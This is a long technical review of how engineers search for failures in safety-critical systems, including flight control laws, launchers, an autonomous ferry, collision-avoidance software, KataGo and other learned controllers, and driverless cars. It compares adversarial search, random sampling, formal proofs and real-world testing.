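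A grid search would have taken too long with 16 inputs. Even if each of the 14 uncertain parameters took only its two extreme values at each of the 30 flight conditions, the grid would need 491,520 runs, or nearly four months at the speed of the earlier grid. Simulated annealing took less than four hours. It also showed the engineers where the design was weak, by finding that an error in the sensor for the Mach number (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound) had the largest effect. Forssell and Hydén did not try random sampling, which would have been a useful baseline.

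A real pilot might move the stick in a more dangerous way than Saab's fixed series. In *Computation of worst-case pilot inputs for clearance of flight control laws*, Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite therefore used a global optimiser to search over the pilot's commands and the aircraft's uncertain parameters together. They found that including the uncertain parameters was important. Commands that are harmless for the expected aircraft may be dangerous for a slightly different one, so searching for the commands first and varying the aircraft afterwards could miss the worst combination.

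### The VEGA launcher

Studies of the European launcher VEGA compared worst-case search with μ analysis and random sampling. *An overview of the RFCS project V&V framework* (2015) used an optimiser to search a detailed nonlinear simulator of the launcher's climb through the atmosphere, and applied μ analysis to a much simpler linear model of the launcher turning from side to side as a rigid body. The engineers first used a sensitivity analysis to select the most critical uncertainties, to make the results easier to compare.

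The paper reports that both methods took only a fraction of the time of a random-sampling campaign, but treats them as complements to it. This is right, because only random sampling can estimate how often the launcher will meet its requirements.

A launcher has to meet many requirements, and the worst case for one may be harmless for another. In *Robust Flight Control System Design Verification and Validation by Multiobjective Worst-case Search*, Joos and Pfifer (2012) searched for violations of eight criteria together, covering aerodynamic load, sideways drift and separation in the first phase of VEGA's flight. Their genetic algorithm returns a set of bad cases, chosen so that no other case is worse than any of them on all eight criteria. One such search can replace eight separate ones, and it shows which requirements tend to fail together. Joos and Pfifer compared its worst cases with those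 from single-criterion searches and from random sampling. They say the method's hardest problem is asserting with confidence that no violation exists, since that requires finding the global optimum.

### Search first, then random runs

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) combined the methods in a different order for HAP-ALPHA, an uncrewed solar-powered aircraft. It has a wingspan of 27 metres, weighs 136 kilograms and is meant to stay at 60,000 to 80,000 feet for months, so gusts affect it strongly. Weiser's *Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System* (2025) describes how DLR began with scripted simulations, then ran a worst-case search, and then used random sampling to examine what the search had found.

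The search varied 11 inputs: altitude, airspeed, gust length and direction, centre of gravity, and six aerodynamic parameters. It found violations of three of the six limits tested. The load factor reached 2.39 against a limit of 2, the aircraft flew 8% faster than its never-exceed speed, and in another case it flew slower than its stall speed. The roll angle and the bending loads on the wing and tail stayed within their limits.

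Weiser then fixed the centre of gravity and the aerodynamic parameters at their values in each of the three violations, and ran 3,000 random simulations per violation, varying only the flight condition and gust. Another 3,000 runs used the expected values. The aircraft exceeded its speed limits only with the unfavourable parameters. But the load factor was almost the same for all four settings, so a better aircraft model or further tuning of the controller was unlikely to help. Weiser concluded that the aircraft should fly only in weather with weaker gusts. The search alone could not have supported this conclusion, because it returned a single bad case in which both the gust and the parameters were unfavourable.

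None of the 12,000 random runs produced a worse value than the search had found, so for each setting the probability of a worse value is at most about one in a thousand per severe gust. The search may still have missed the overall worst case, because the random runs included no new combinations of the seven other parameters. Another few thousand runs with all 11 inputs varying would have tested such combinations. The whole procedure takes less than a day on an ordinary computer, so the extra runs would be practical.

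### An autonomous ferry

The milliAmpere 2 is a small electric ferry that carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim, Norway, during a three-week trial in 2022. In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel applied adaptive stress testing to an earlier version of its collision-avoidance system, which changes the ferry's speed but not its course. The search steered the other vessels and added noise to the ferry's estimates of their positions. In 50,000 simulated trips, it caused 4,493 collisions when it chose the disturbances directly and 4,035 when it chose only random seeds.

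At first, most of the collisions the search found involved a vessel ramming the ferry while it was stationary. Vatle and colleagues then changed the specification to count a collision only if the ferry was moving. This excluded the most obvious cases, but the other vessels still often behaved irrationally. In one collision, a vessel travelling at 4.6 metres per second turned towards the ferry seven seconds before impact. The ferry had little chance of escaping, because its top speed is 1.2 metres per second and it updates its information on surrounding traffic only every four seconds.

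Vatle and colleagues did not run random sampling for comparison, so it is unclear how much the search contributed. The experiment does provide evidence that a search that controls only the random seeds can find almost as many failures as one with full access to the simulator, which is useful to testers whose supplier keeps the software closed. The collisions do not measure the ferry's safety, because there is no estimate of how often vessels behave in these ways.

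### Published successes and simulator errors

These case studies are a poor guide to how often adversarial search is worth the effort, partly because a team that spends a month searching and finds nothing usually has nothing to publish. Researchers also choose the system, the specification and the baseline. Some of those who developed adaptive stress testing carried out both the ACAS X and the flight-management studies, and they knew how to make the method work, which another team might not. In the benchmark competition, where every tool was tested on the same specifications, random sampling was often as good as the searches or better.

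All the studies also assume that the simulator is correct. Random sampling spreads its runs over the whole model, so an error in a rarely reached part has little effect on its results. An adversarial search may concentrate on that part if the error makes the system look unsafe there. A simulator may also leave out conditions that would cause a real failure, as the one in the ACAS X tests may have done by modeling sensors without noise.

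The ACAS X and flight-management studies avoided part of this problem by testing the actual software instead of a model of it. If a prototype gives bad advice for a series of sensor readings in simulation, it would give the same advice in an aircraft that received those readings. However, the simulated pilots and aircraft may be unrealistic, and such readings may never occur in flight. The ACAS X developers later used flight tests to check and correct their simulation tools.

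### The launcher engineers' case for random sampling

Designing for the worst case can also make a vehicle needlessly large, because it may be extremely improbable that every uncertain input takes its worst value at once. Carson, Lindemuth and Mich, who studied how accurately the thrust of NASA's Ares I launcher had to point, describe the traditional practice of setting each input at either its expected or its worst value. Hanson and Hall, in *Learning About Ares I from Monte Carlo Simulation*, explain how engineers used random simulations, which rarely draw many extreme values at once, to understand how Ares I would behave and to help design it.

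The effect can be very large. Suppose that nine independent uncertainties affect how much a launcher can carry, and that each reduces the payload by 100 kilograms when it is one standard deviation worse than expected. Hanson and Beard, in *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, combine such effects by the root of the sum of their squares:

standard deviation of the payload = √(9 × 100²) = 300 kg

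If the payload follows a bell curve, a reserve of three standard deviations, or 900 kilograms, is enough for 99.865% of vehicles. An engineer who instead sets all nine inputs three standard deviations from their expected values needs a reserve of 2,700 kilograms, or nine standard deviations of the payload. The launcher would have to be much larger to provide this reserve, which only about one vehicle in 10¹⁹ would exceed.

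A worst-case search over the nine ranges would return this useless corner because the shape of the disturbance set allows every input to be at its extreme at once. If the set is instead limited to combinations whose squared deviations, measured in standard deviations, add up to at most nine, the worst case is 900 kilograms.

Although Hanson and Beard argue for random sampling, one step of their method is also a search for the most likely bad case. They calculate the payload loss the design must allow for, then find the most probable combination of inputs that produces it. In their example, each input is one standard deviation worse than expected. They call the resulting heavy, slow vehicle "sluggish". They construct a light, fast "sporty" vehicle in the same way, because it meets higher air pressure and heating.

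Engineers then run random simulations of each of these vehicles separately, because some uncertainties disappear before launch. They weigh the parts, fire the upper-stage engine on a test stand and estimate the burn rate of the solid rocket, so by launch day they know roughly which kind of vehicle they have. A simulation that mixed all the vehicles together could hide a serious problem. If one vehicle in a hundred is sluggish and fails on 10% of its flights, while the others never fail, the overall failure rate is only 0.1%. That would meet a limit of 0.135%, even though the sluggish vehicle would be unsafe to launch.

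### Accepting bad designs and rejecting good ones

NASA's requirements for such simulations typically allow a 10% "consumer risk", the chance of accepting a design that does not meet its requirement. To show that at most 0.135% of flights fail, an engineer needs 1,705 random runs with no failures, 2,880 with at most one, or 11,410 with at most ten.

Hanson and Beard point out that short tests also reject many good designs. Suppose the limit is 0.27% and the design fails in 0.20% of cases. A test of 2,000 runs that allows two failures rejects this acceptable design about 75% of the time. With 20,000 runs and 44 permitted failures, the figure falls to about 25%, and with 200,000 runs it is close to zero. Engineers who can run only short tests have to make the vehicle better than required, so random sampling can lead to overdesign too.

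Hanson and Beard make an exception for some inputs that affect flight control, such as the aerodynamic moment that pitches the vehicle up or down. Engineers do not know the exact value of this moment, but it hardly changes between flights, so an unfavourable value would affect every launch. Hanson and Beard include such inputs in the random simulations but also advise testing each one separately. If the vehicle is particularly sensitive to one of them, the design should still work when that input has a bad value, even if that value is unlikely.

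## Experiments on learned controllers and game-playing agents

Engineers wrote the rules or calculated the settings of most of the controllers described so far. A learned controller is a neural network that learns its behaviour in training, often through reinforcement learning, which is designed to achieve a high average reward. Rare failures hardly affect that average, so training may not remove them.

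### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how hard such failures are to find in two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drives a car around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, an agent has to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose. After training for just under 300,000 episodes (runs), the median humanoid agent fell once in every 110,000. A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the agent needed to learn the task.

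An agent fails often early in training, and the training program records where. Uesato and colleagues trained a second neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration in the agent's actions. Their search draws a batch of starting conditions from their usual distribution, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats until the agent fails. They also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. The table gives the median, over five agents, of the expected number of episodes needed to find a failure.

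| Task | Random testing | Replaying old failures | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | no failures found | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the search took 76 minutes, including training the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing. Replaying old failures found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, which had learned to handle those poses but still fell from others.

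The humanoid agent fell in about 3% of the episodes that the predictor chose, roughly 3,000 times its normal rate. The starting poses in these episodes all came from the usual distribution, so the failures could have occurred in ordinary operation. This answers the objection that adversarial search finds failures only by using unrealistic disturbances. However, Uesato and colleagues did not compare their method with searches that use a robustness score. They argue that such searches do badly when each run yields only a pass or fail, but they could have used the lowest height of the humanoid's head as a score.

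The predictor also improves importance sampling. The proposal distribution multiplies the normal probability of each starting condition by the square root of its predicted failure probability. If one pose has four times the predicted failure probability of another, it is sampled twice as often as the other, relative to their normal frequencies. To estimate the humanoid's failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, this method needed 15,000 episodes, while random sampling needed 510,000. For driving, it needed 750 episodes and random sampling needed 11,000. Uesato and colleagues checked the estimates against millions of random episodes, which would have shown that the estimates were too low if the predictor had missed a large share of the failures.

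They then tried to find the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing produced no failures in 36 of them, so they could not use it to rank those 36. With importance sampling, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they could expect to pick with random testing.

This approach depends on the finished agent failing in ways similar to its weaker predecessors. If late training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor has no examples of it. A tester can guard against this by also sampling at random, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

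### A weak opponent that beats a superhuman program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, capture groups by surrounding them, and compete to control more of the board. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search looks ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Here the disturbance is the opponent's sequence of legal moves.

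Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary by playing it against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. Its tree search predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, without access to the network's weights. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones that searched more, since an adversary that loses every game learns little.

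The first adversary took 20 GPU-days to train, about 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy with a simple rule and trained a new adversary, which found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, this adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games.

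Human amateurs can beat the adversary, so its wins against KataGo did not come from being good at Go. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. The expert also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received a head start of two stones against a newer KataGo in July 2026 and won by two games to one, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

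Many people had played against KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had found the weakness. KataGo's probability of failing in this way must have been tiny against ordinary opponents, but it became large once an opponent knew how to exploit the weakness. A tiny failure probability may be good enough for a system that only has to withstand wind, because wind doesn't change in response to earlier failures. It is much less reassuring for a system that faces hackers or enemy pilots, because they can repeat a disturbance that worked, and the disturbance model then no longer describes what they do.

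At least two other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but remarkable for an opponent that loses to amateurs. They also suggest that a tester who cannot query a closed system could search for failures in a similar open one and try them on the closed one.

### Feeding failures back into training

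In adversarial training, the agent trains on failures that a search has found, so that it learns to handle them. KataGo's developer began doing this in December 2022, by starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the adversary lost all 50 of its test games against a new network using only 32 visits. The 3/n rule puts its chance of winning below about 6%, but that bound applies only to this adversary. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring.

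Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one, they put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. In the other, they built a new Go program with a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, in case that type of network caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defence. The last column of the table gives the adversary's compute as a share of the defender's.

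| Defender | Visits | Adversary's win rate | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure overstates the compute used to attack the transformer, because it includes all the training of the original adversary, from which the new one started. The extra training took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer program itself.

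Most of the new attacks were again rings, with differences in size, shape or the stones inside. People find these differences unimportant, and an amateur can defend against all the attacks almost every time. The defended networks seem to have learned the particular rings they saw in training but not the general principle. Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolutional networks as the cause and suspect self-play instead, because an agent that plays only copies of itself may never explore such positions. They also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

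The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo won the great majority of games against every adversary it had trained against, at least when it used some search. One new adversary, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence also somewhat weakened KataGo's normal play. At 4,096 visits, the undefended KataGo beat the nine-round version in 66% of games.

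Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so faster searches would allow the defender to train against many more attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a 2025 thesis, reports that one candidate for a faster search, a method called MADRID, needs no trained adversary to find situations in which game-playing agents do badly.

According to KataGo's website, its main training run switched in August 2026 to transformer networks, which are stronger than all its earlier networks. The experiment with the smaller transformer program gives little reason to expect that the switch alone will remove the weakness. Testing this would require training a new adversary against the new networks. As in 2023, the old adversaries' failure to win would be little evidence that the weakness is gone.

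Tseng and colleagues also propose a specification that is useful outside Go. A system fails it if an all-knowing observer could pick a moment for a person of ordinary skill to take over, and that person, without hindsight, would then consistently do much better. KataGo failed this test with every defence. A car that hits a pedestrian no driver could have avoided would pass, so a search would not waste computation on such collisions.

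### Tests of learned controllers since 2025

With learned controllers, the adversary usually alters the sensor readings they receive. *SAJA* (2025) describes two ways of training a controller against such an adversary, ATLA and PAAD. In ATLA, the adversary is a learning agent that adds a disturbance to each reading and is rewarded whenever the controller loses reward. The controller and adversary train in alternation. In PAAD, a "director" network picks the action that would do the most harm, and the method then searches for a change in the readings that would make the controller choose it.

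How robust the resulting controllers appear depends on how thoroughly the tester searches for strong adversaries. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 PAAD-type adversaries that differed in their training settings. The strongest 5% of adversaries, about 22 of them, differed greatly from one defence to another. A tester who tunes an adversary against one controller and then uses it on another will therefore probably overestimate how robust the second one is. Earlier studies had tried as few as 30 settings and often did not report which ones.

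The paper combines the scores from its many adversaries using conditional value at risk, the average score over the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 5%, this would be the average over the 22 strongest adversaries, and with α = 100% it would be the ordinary average. A small α approximates the worst case without relying on a single run, which may have been a fluke.

Even a modest change to the adversary can greatly lower a learned agent's score. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) examined two agents that defend a simulated computer network. The benchmark's standard attacker chooses its next action from a table of probabilities. The paper changed six rows of this table by hand to make the attacker concentrate on doing damage.

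| Defender | Score against the standard attacker | Score against the harsher attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 |

Both agents lost about six times as much, and the worst case may be worse still because nobody searched for the most damaging table. H-MARL Expert, which had the better standard score, also lost less against both attackers. This is weak evidence that average scores predict performance under attack, because it covers only two agents, and in Go average scores clearly did not predict it.

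### Proofs about neural networks

New searches keep finding failures in defended agents, so a proof that none exist would be valuable. Many networks consist of neurons that add up their weighted inputs and then apply the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Once the set of positive neurons is fixed, the network becomes a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly.

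Take a network with one input x between −5 and 5 and the output

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

Proving that y never exceeds 1 requires checking only three cases. If x is negative, y is 0. If x is between 0 and 1, y equals x. If x is above 1, y is x − (x − 1) = 1. But each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 100 neurons may have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the main limit on the size of network such provers can handle.

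*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that avoids most of these cases. It combines the network's equations with the condition that the output violates the specification, then searches for an input that satisfies them all. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for verifying convolutional networks, explains that the solver at first lets a neuron's input and output disagree with the ReLU function and repairs the disagreements as it goes. It splits a neuron into two cases only when it has to. Any solution it finds is a counterexample, and if it can show that none exists, the specification holds.

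The solver proved properties of neural networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, in which networks replaced very large tables of advice. These networks were about ten times as large as those that earlier methods could handle. Such a proof might show, for example, that a network never advises a turn towards an aircraft in a certain range of positions, but it does not show that the two aircraft will stay apart, which also depends on how they move after each piece of advice.

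Newer tools analyse the network and the machine together by combining bounds on the network's output with reachability analysis. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe a yearly competition for these tools, related to the one for falsification tools. The 2025 competition had five tools and 12 benchmarks. One benchmark is a simplified version of ACAS X that advises a pilot once a second while another aircraft approaches. The controllers are small. One for cruise control has five layers of 20 neurons each, and one that steers a vehicle to a target has a single hidden layer of 500. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that provers still cannot handle the very large networks used in many real applications.

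The tools combine search with proof. CORA, for example, first simulates random runs. If a run violates the specification, CORA confirms the violation with reachability analysis, because simulations contain small numerical errors. Otherwise it tries to prove that no violation exists. The results also depend on how a tool models the controller. On two benchmarks, immrax's results differed from those of the other tools because it modeled the network as updating its commands continuously, while the others modeled updates at fixed intervals.

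The proofs cover only narrow sets of conditions. In the cruise control benchmark, the car in front brakes in one fixed way, and the tools have to show that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The car behind starts at a speed between 30 and 30.2, and the one in front at a speed between 32 and 32.2. With ranges this narrow, covering every pair of speeds between 20 and 40 would take 10,000 proofs for this braking manoeuvre alone. The tools may be able to handle wider ranges, but their bounds tend to become looser as the ranges widen.

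## Flight tests, track tests and operating records

Proofs and simulations describe a model, so the failures they find matter only if the real machine would fail too. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked this with a real car at a test facility in Concord, California. They built a detailed digital copy of part of the site and ran Apollo, an open-source self-driving program, in it. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated partway and walked on. Three numbers described the pedestrian's movement: the delay before setting off, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the hesitation. The specification required the car's centre to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre.

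Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 cases, of which 2% violated the specification. They picked seven to repeat on a track: two that had failed, three that had passed but were close to failing cases, and two that had passed and had only passing cases nearby. They ran each case two to five times, using a motorised platform to pull a pedestrian dummy in front of a Lincoln sedan running Apollo.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Violations on the track |
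|---|---|---|
| Failed | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, close to failing cases | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, only safe neighbours | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight runs expected to fail did fail (62.5%), one of them with a collision, and 93.3% of the runs expected to be safe were safe. The first figure is very rough, since the true share could be anywhere from about 24% to 91% even if the eight runs were independent. But the simulator clearly helped to choose the tests, because eight random cases would most likely have produced no violation if such cases fail as rarely on the track as in simulation.

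The one unexpected violation was a near miss on the track, at 1.94 metres from the pedestrian. In simulation, the car had stayed 5.85 metres away in the same case, the second-largest distance of the seven, so the robustness score did not indicate a risk. The only sign of one was that similar cases had failed, and an engineer who chose track tests by score alone would have skipped this case.

### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

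Some of the disagreement came from the test equipment. The platform could not start automatically at the right moment, so an operator watched a countdown and triggered it by hand. GPS errors could also shift the car's starting position. The simulator may have contributed too, because it produced sparser laser-scanner data than the real sensor and may have modelled the car's motion imprecisely. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation, which could change its timing.

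To remove the effect of the trigger, Fremont and colleagues measured the dummy's actual motion in four track runs, then simulated each run five times. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator modelled a slight uphill slope inaccurately. The simulations differed from the track runs by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, on a measure that takes the worst mismatch in position or time. Repeated simulations of one case differed from each other by 1 to 4 on the same measure. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator was good enough for choosing tests but not for deriving guarantees about the real car.

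They also replayed the six violations to see what had gone wrong. In the one that ended in a collision, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second beforehand. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first. A simulator with crude images could reveal this indecision, but finding missed detections depends much more on realistic sensor data.

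The experiment provides only limited evidence about adversarial search, because the program drew its 1,294 cases at random and did not use the scores to look for worse ones. Of the failures an optimiser finds, a larger share might exist only in the simulator. Track tests are the obvious way to check, but they are slow. Eight people spent half a day setting up, and another half day was enough for only about 25 runs. At that pace, running every simulated case once would have taken about 52 half-days.

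### A real car among simulated ones

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023) combined the two settings. A real car drove among simulated traffic on highway and urban test tracks. Reinforcement learning trained the simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most likely to matter. Nearly all of an ordinary drive is uneventful and gives the simulated drivers nothing to learn from, so Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data, which is why they call the learning "dense". Importance-sampling weights then corrected the estimated crash rate for the added danger.

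They reported that this was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. That is plausible for rare crashes, because any good importance-sampling method gains more over random sampling as failures become rarer, so the figure does not show how the method compares with other searches. The estimate also depends on how well the traffic model describes human drivers. Since the car's sensors could not see the simulated vehicles, the test could not have revealed a missed detection like the one behind the collision in Concord. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments, which extends the idea but does not replicate the track result.

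### Flying ACAS X

Katz and colleagues describe how the developers of ACAS X flight-tested it in two stages. In the first, pilots flew 279 scripted encounters in controlled airspace. The aircraft had to stay safely apart at all times, so these flights could not reproduce the near mid-air collisions that searches had found. There were also far too few encounters to measure how often the system fails, since the simulated rate was 1.74 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, or about one in 5,700.

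The team used the data mainly to check and correct its simulators, but it also learned what pilots thought of the alerts and found several performance problems to fix.

In the second stage, line pilots flew with the system across the United States for nine months, testing it in whatever encounters occurred. The flights showed that the developers needed to change the logic for traffic alerts, which point out nearby aircraft without advising a manoeuvre, and adjust the tracker, which estimates where those aircraft are. The stress tests by Lee and colleagues could hardly have found either problem, because their simulator had perfect sensors and left out traffic alerts. A similar trial of TCAS had exposed surveillance problems and led its developers to raise the altitude below which it stays silent.

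Nine months of flying can expose only problems that occur fairly often. It would almost certainly have missed a fault like the one on Qantas flight 72, which appeared once in 28 million hours. Monitoring therefore continues once a system is in service. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message whenever they advise a manoeuvre, and research groups collect these messages. ACAS X's developers used what they learned from the TCAS messages to cut unwanted alerts.

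### Fifty-five years of mid-air collisions

According to Katz and colleagues, worldwide jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025, to more than 75 million flight hours a year. Over the same period, the risk of a mid-air collision fell by a factor of nearly 100, to about one per 650 million flight hours.

That is an excellent record, but it reflects the whole system of radar, controllers, procedures, transponders and collision avoidance, so it doesn't show how much TCAS contributed. It also rests on very few events. At today's traffic, the rate amounts to about one collision every nine years. If exactly one collision had occurred in 650 million hours, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from one in 26 billion hours to one in 117 million.

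In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., ending nine years without a mid-air collision involving a jet airliner anywhere in the world. The wider system failed, but TCAS performed as intended, so no test of TCAS against its own specification would have counted the accident as a failure. Katz and colleagues cite the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters with a new version, ACAS Xr. Light aircraft and other general aviation in the United States have about one mid-air collision in 4 million hours, 160 times the rate for jets.

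Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take three billion hours without a failure, which even all the world's jets together would need 40 years to fly.

### Millions of miles without a driver

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the corresponding calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, driverless cars would have to cover

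3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on the market.

Commercial driverless cars have since covered about that distance. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Its published figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they can't be used directly in the calculation above, but they can be compared with figures for human drivers. The rates are crashes per million miles.

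| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The difference is too large to be due to chance, even if the estimate for human drivers were three times too high.

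The estimate for human drivers is nevertheless the weakest part of the comparison. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police, and adjusts it for the streets where its cars drive most. The resulting human rates range from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's range only from 0.52 to 0.86, so the percentage for a given city depends mostly on the human rate.

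Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, used a different method in their independent study, *Rise of the machines* (2026). They read descriptions of the crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives Waymo's rate as 1.28 per million miles, over about 50 million driverless miles, and the human rate as 4.06. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reported that Waymo did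 worse than human drivers in Austin, though the data end in 2024. Waymo's own, newer figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes.

The two analyses count different crashes, so their percentages need not agree. Together they are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the roads where the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) describes these roads as exclusively urban and mapped in advance.

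### Stopped school buses

A fleet can have a record like this and still fail repeatedly in one situation. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front, near the children getting off, and away past the stop arm. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) learned of this from the media and opened an investigation, described in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Since the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

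Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. This could happen even if the old feature and the new predictor each worked correctly by themselves.

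The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, engineers identified the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had corrected software by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, which makes this one type of violation about as common as injury crashes of every kind in Waymo's record. The crash statistics exclude it because they cover only crashes in which a Waymo car made contact with something, so a good average is compatible with the recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when the company announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians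 than human drivers.

The correction did not end the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the correction (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The correction may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and the period since then may cover up to a year. If the cars met five times as many stopped buses in the later period, most of the incidents would have come after the correction even if it had prevented three quarters of the violations that would otherwise have happened after it. NHTSA has kept the total number confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

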